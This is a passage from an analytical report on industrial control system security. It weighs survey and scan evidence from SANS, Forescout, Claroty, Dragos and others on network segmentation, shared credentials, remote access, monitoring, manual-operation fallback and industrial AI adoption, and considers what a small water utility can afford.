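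A wrong rejection would cost little in this case. If the simulation wrongly blocked 5% of the scheduling agent's nightly set points, the utility would keep its previous schedule on about 18 nights a year and pay somewhat more for electricity. The previous schedule must also be safe for that night, so the utility would have to check it before a holiday weekend or a pump repair.

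## Surveys and field observations of how boundaries are kept

A broker, a separate login or a float switch protects a plant only if someone installs and maintains it. The newest broad evidence on how often that happens is a survey of 696 industrial security professionals that SANS published on 10 November 2026. Hinton (2026), in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?*, notes that seven vendors sponsored the survey and several sell tools for monitoring industrial networks. Respondents chose whether to take part and described their own organisations, so the results may not represent industry as a whole.

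### Shared accounts and remote access

Muncaster (2026), in *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds*, reports that 34% of survey respondents had an incident in their control systems in the past 12 months. The two most common types were ransomware and compromised credentials shared between IT and OT, each of which played a part in 31% of the incidents.

If the 31% applies to the respondents who had incidents, then about 11% of the whole sample (0.34 × 0.31) had shared credentials that someone compromised within a single year, so the credential route was open in those organisations. This 11% is a rough minimum for the proportion of plants that share accounts, since a plant can share them for years without an incident.

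The previous year's survey, SANS's *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (2025), has the clearest figures on remote access. Half of the incidents reported by its 330 respondents began with unauthorised external access, and fewer than 15% of organisations had advanced controls on remote access, according to *Number of ICS/OT Cyber Incidents Raises Alarms*. Some of the others may still require a second proof of identity but not consider that an advanced control.

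TXOne Networks' *2026 Annual OT/ICS Cybersecurity Report* (2026) seems to conflict with this. In its survey of 200 senior executives, 96% of OT security incidents originated in compromised IT. Both can be true, because an intruder who logs in from outside often reaches the office network first. TXOne sells OT security, and executives may know less than engineers about how an intruder got in.

### Segmentation

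*Network Segmentation Failures Expand the Corporate Attack Surface* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Forescout, another security vendor, analysed 47,700 real network segments in several industries rather than using a survey. Only 13% of the segments with OT devices contained nothing else. Nearly half of those with OT or medical devices also contained both office IT and internet-connected devices such as cameras.

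This is poor separation by the standards of the zone-and-conduit approach, but it does not mean that 87% of plants have flat networks. SCADA servers and operators' screens run on ordinary computers, so if Forescout classes those computers as IT, a well-designed zone with a PLC and its SCADA server would count as mixed. The figures also show only which devices share a segment, not which traffic the firewalls between segments allow.

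Claroty's *New Research Uncovers Tens of Thousands of Consumer Devices* (2026) reports gaming consoles, entertainment devices and connected cars on operational networks. The research covers more than 45 million devices at 30,000 sites, so tens of thousands is at most about 0.2% of the total, and some of the networks belong to hospitals and commercial buildings. The finding is still useful because one unexpected device can connect two networks that the owner's diagram shows as separate.

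Dragos's latest annual review offers some evidence that separation helps. In SANS's summary, intruders moved quickly through flat networks, while similar intrusions in well-structured ones were slower, easier to notice and easier to manage. SANS attributes the difference to structure and not to tools or staffing. According to Dragos's *Launched* (2026), the review draws on data from the company's monitoring platform, incident response cases, consulting work and research on attackers. Its evidence from inside plants therefore comes largely from organisations that had bought monitoring or asked for help. Those with well-structured networks may also have had better staff, which would make the network's effect hard to isolate.

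*State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025) reports that regulated sites had about as many incidents as others but roughly 50% fewer financial losses and safety impacts. This is weak evidence for mandatory controls because the number of cases is small. About 71 of the 330 respondents had an incident, and if 8% of those affected safety, the comparison of safety impacts rests on about six cases.

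### Controllers reachable from the internet

Internet scans can find exposed controllers without asking their owners. In 2024, the scanning company Censys counted more than 145,000 industrial control services reachable from the internet, in 175 countries. The count is two years old, and a "service" might be a water pump, an office building's heating or a decoy set up by researchers. Still, it shows that the exposed Siemens controllers in the August advisory are part of a large population of exposed systems.

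Scans also miss anything that is not directly on the internet, such as a link from an office agent to a PLC, or the private mobile network through which attackers reached the smaller Polish heat plant. A utility could therefore pass a scan and still have an open route for commands to its controllers.

Firewall records show some of what scans miss. Palo Alto Networks' *Intelligence-Driven Active Defense Report 2026* (2026), which Siemens and Idaho National Laboratory helped prepare, used data from more than 61,000 firewalls in OT environments. In a post on the same research, *OT Leaders Share Unique Insights on the Industrial Risk Landscape* (2026), the company says exposure is expanding rapidly. The company sells the firewalls, and the data exclude plants without one, which may be worse protected.

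Attackers can enter a network by exploiting the firewall itself. SANS respondents said attackers exploited a firewall or another device at the network's edge in 24% of incidents.

### Monitoring inside OT

Only 13% of SANS respondents reported full visibility across IT and OT, meaning they could observe every stage of an attack. In an October survey, 68% of critical infrastructure leaders could not see every connected asset (Pogorelec, 2026, *Even with OT network visibility, critical infrastructure operators struggle with legacy equipment*). Up to 32% could, more than twice the SANS figure, but seeing that a device exists is easier than seeing what an intruder does to it.

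Monitoring can also cover one Purdue level and miss another. At the water utility, staff might see the scheduling agent's request arrive at a site server but not see the new set point reach the PLC.

SANS respondents found 41% of incidents within 24 hours, down from more than half in each of the two previous years. By comparison, the water in the earlier tank example reached the trip after two and a half hours. Dedicated OT monitoring found 38% of incidents, IT perimeter tools 31% and human operators 20%. These shares depend on how many sites have each tool, so they do not show which works best. Sites with little monitoring also miss incidents, so their incident counts are too low.

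### Running by hand

The Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group campaigning for federal OT rules, published *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* on 17 November. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, says the coalition cites a SANS survey in which only 15% of respondents could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours. This is almost certainly the survey SANS published a week before the coalition's report, which has the same figure and threshold.

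The full answers are less bleak and more uncertain than the 15% suggests, since another 34% said they were partially capable and 40% did not know. Zorz (2026), in *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*, explains that respondents judged whether critical processes could sustain safe production without centralised control such as SCADA.

Losing SCADA is harder on a plant than losing the office systems. If an office agent deletes a server that the water utility relies on, an isolated plant may still have working SCADA screens and need nobody at the valves. The 15% therefore measures the fallback for a plant whose control system has also failed, or whose staff no longer trust it, rather than how many plants could withstand a failure through the dependency route.

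In a separate survey, SANS asked senior security executives what would happen to production if office IT were completely compromised. All expected it to continue, 38% indefinitely on isolated control systems and 62% for a time on manual controls. Little testing supports this optimism. Only 14% reported routine technical checks, and just 58% of programmes required plant managers and frontline operators to attend exercises, compared with 83% for office IT security staff. SANS did not disclose how many executives answered, so these percentages deserve less weight than the main survey's.

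Forty-eight hours is also a modest target. In at least 42% of ransomware incidents, the facility or system was down for more than a week. Among all respondents, 27% believed they could restore their most critical facility within a day, compared with 46% among organisations that test their plans every year and include control systems in their continuity planning. Both figures are respondents' estimates, and nobody timed a recovery. Hinton cites a finding by Cohesity, a data protection company, that real recoveries take about twice as long as planned.

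Self-ratings can fall as an organisation improves. In Fortinet's *2026 State of OT and Cybersecurity Report* (2026), the share of respondents at the lowest level of process maturity rose from 1% to 5% in a year. Fortinet attributes the changed ratings partly to experience, since more operators now recognise where their systems remain exposed. If Fortinet is right, the 40% who told SANS they did not know may understand their plants better than some who were sure.

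### Why incident rates differ

Other vendors report higher incident rates than SANS. *Manufacturers Investing in Security, but Not Resilient* (gHale, 2026) covers a survey by the control-system maker Rockwell Automation, and Claroty's *New Research Finds 58% of Cyber-Physical System Operators* (2026) describes a much larger survey. TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* gives a far smaller number from Waterfall, which counted attacks instead of companies.

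| Survey or count | Who answered | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANS, 2026 | 696 industrial security professionals | Incident in control systems | 34% |
| Rockwell Automation, 2026 | Industrial organisations | Any cyber incident | 46% |
| Claroty, 2026 | 2,000 business and technology leaders | Attack affecting operational environments | 58% |
| TXOne Networks, 2025 | 200 senior executives | Incident during 2025 | 60% |
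| Waterfall, 2025 | No one; a worldwide count | Attack with physical impact | 57 attacks |

Much of the spread probably comes from different definitions of an incident. Rockwell counts an encrypted payroll server as a cyber incident, but SANS does not count it as a control system incident. Companies that sell protection also have a reason to choose broad definitions.

Waterfall counted 57 attacks, whereas about 170 respondents in one SANS sample had downtime, if SANS's 72% figure for incidents also holds for the respondents who reported them. SANS counted downtime of a "facility or system", so a failed historian would qualify even if every pump kept running. Waterfall can count only the attacks it learns about. The number of plants in which an office failure stopped equipment lies somewhere between these extremes, and neither method is enough to determine where.

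The rise in SANS's own rate, from 22% to 34%, is too large to be chance if both samples were random. But the sample more than doubled, and the newer one may include a larger share of people from organisations that had been attacked.

### How many industrial companies use agents

Cisco's *2026 State of Industrial AI Report* (2026) has the highest adoption figure, with 61% of respondents saying AI was already in broad or mature deployment, according to TechInformed. Cisco surveyed more than 1,000 decision-makers at industrial companies with annual revenue above $100 million. The survey covered 19 countries and 21 sectors, including manufacturing, utilities and transport.

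The 7.9% that Nozomi Networks published in July covers only AI for OT security, so it doesn't necessarily conflict with Cisco's figure. A factory that uses AI cameras to inspect welds would count towards Cisco's figure but not Nozomi's. Takepoint, which ran Nozomi's survey, posted *AI in OT Cybersecurity Industry Survey 2026* (2026) as a public web form, so people already interested in AI were probably more likely to fill it in.

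SANS found that 33% of respondents were deploying "AI or automation tools" to cope with staff shortages, most often to detect threats and anomalies. Because that category includes automation, some of the tools may not use AI.

None of these figures separates agents from other AI, gives a Purdue level or distinguishes read from write access, so they cannot show how many companies have an agent that can change a set point, as the utility's scheduling agent can. SANS's *AI Threats to OT and ICS Security* (2026) announces an October session with OPSWAT that will present survey data on cloud AI with "write-back access to control systems". The topic suggests that the organisers think such connections exist, but the announcement gives no number.

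The evidence on agents specifically consists of descriptions by CISA and by Krans and Idzikowski, which suggest that most agents can read plant data but not write to controllers. Product announcements add little, because a product may have few users, and those users may have switched off its write functions. A company can find out whether its own agents have write access by listing every account that can change a value in OT and checking which of them an agent can use.

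### What a small utility can afford

Small utilities are largely absent from the adoption figures because Cisco left out companies with revenue below $100 million. The recommended controls also cost these utilities the most relative to income. In the SANS survey, 43% named budget as the main barrier to better detection. The Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition wants more funding for operators with few resources, though some of that money would go to its own members.

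John Strand, owner of Black Hills Information Security, told The IT Nerd that the coalition's recommendations are good advice but 15 or 20 years late. Operators cannot easily replace systems that have run for decades, and some cannot even be isolated without serious operational problems. He thinks standards often ignore this. His objection is strong against advice to replace old controllers or rebuild a network, but much less so against limits on AI agents, because a utility that has not yet connected an agent to its plant has nothing to replace. If it refuses the agent a plant account, it gives up only the savings the agent might have made.

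Several other measures need staff time more than equipment. A small utility can change factory passwords, give operators plant passwords they use nowhere else, ask each supplier what remote access it has set up, and switch that access off between visits. A float switch on one tower is a far smaller project than dividing the whole network into zones. Continuous monitoring is harder, because somebody has to read the alerts, including at night.

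Manual operation also depends on people. In the SANS survey, 68% said that losing one or two key individuals would delay their response to an incident or put it at severe risk. Suppose a utility has two operators and three pumping sites, and each site needs someone present when SCADA is down. Covering the sites for 48 hours takes 3 × 48 = 144 working hours, or 72 from each operator in two days, which is impossible. If one visit every six hours is enough, and a visit with travel takes an hour, the total falls to 24 hours, or 12 each. The utility could run a drill to find out whether its sites need constant staffing or only visits. If they need constant staffing, an arrangement to borrow operators from a neighbouring town could help.
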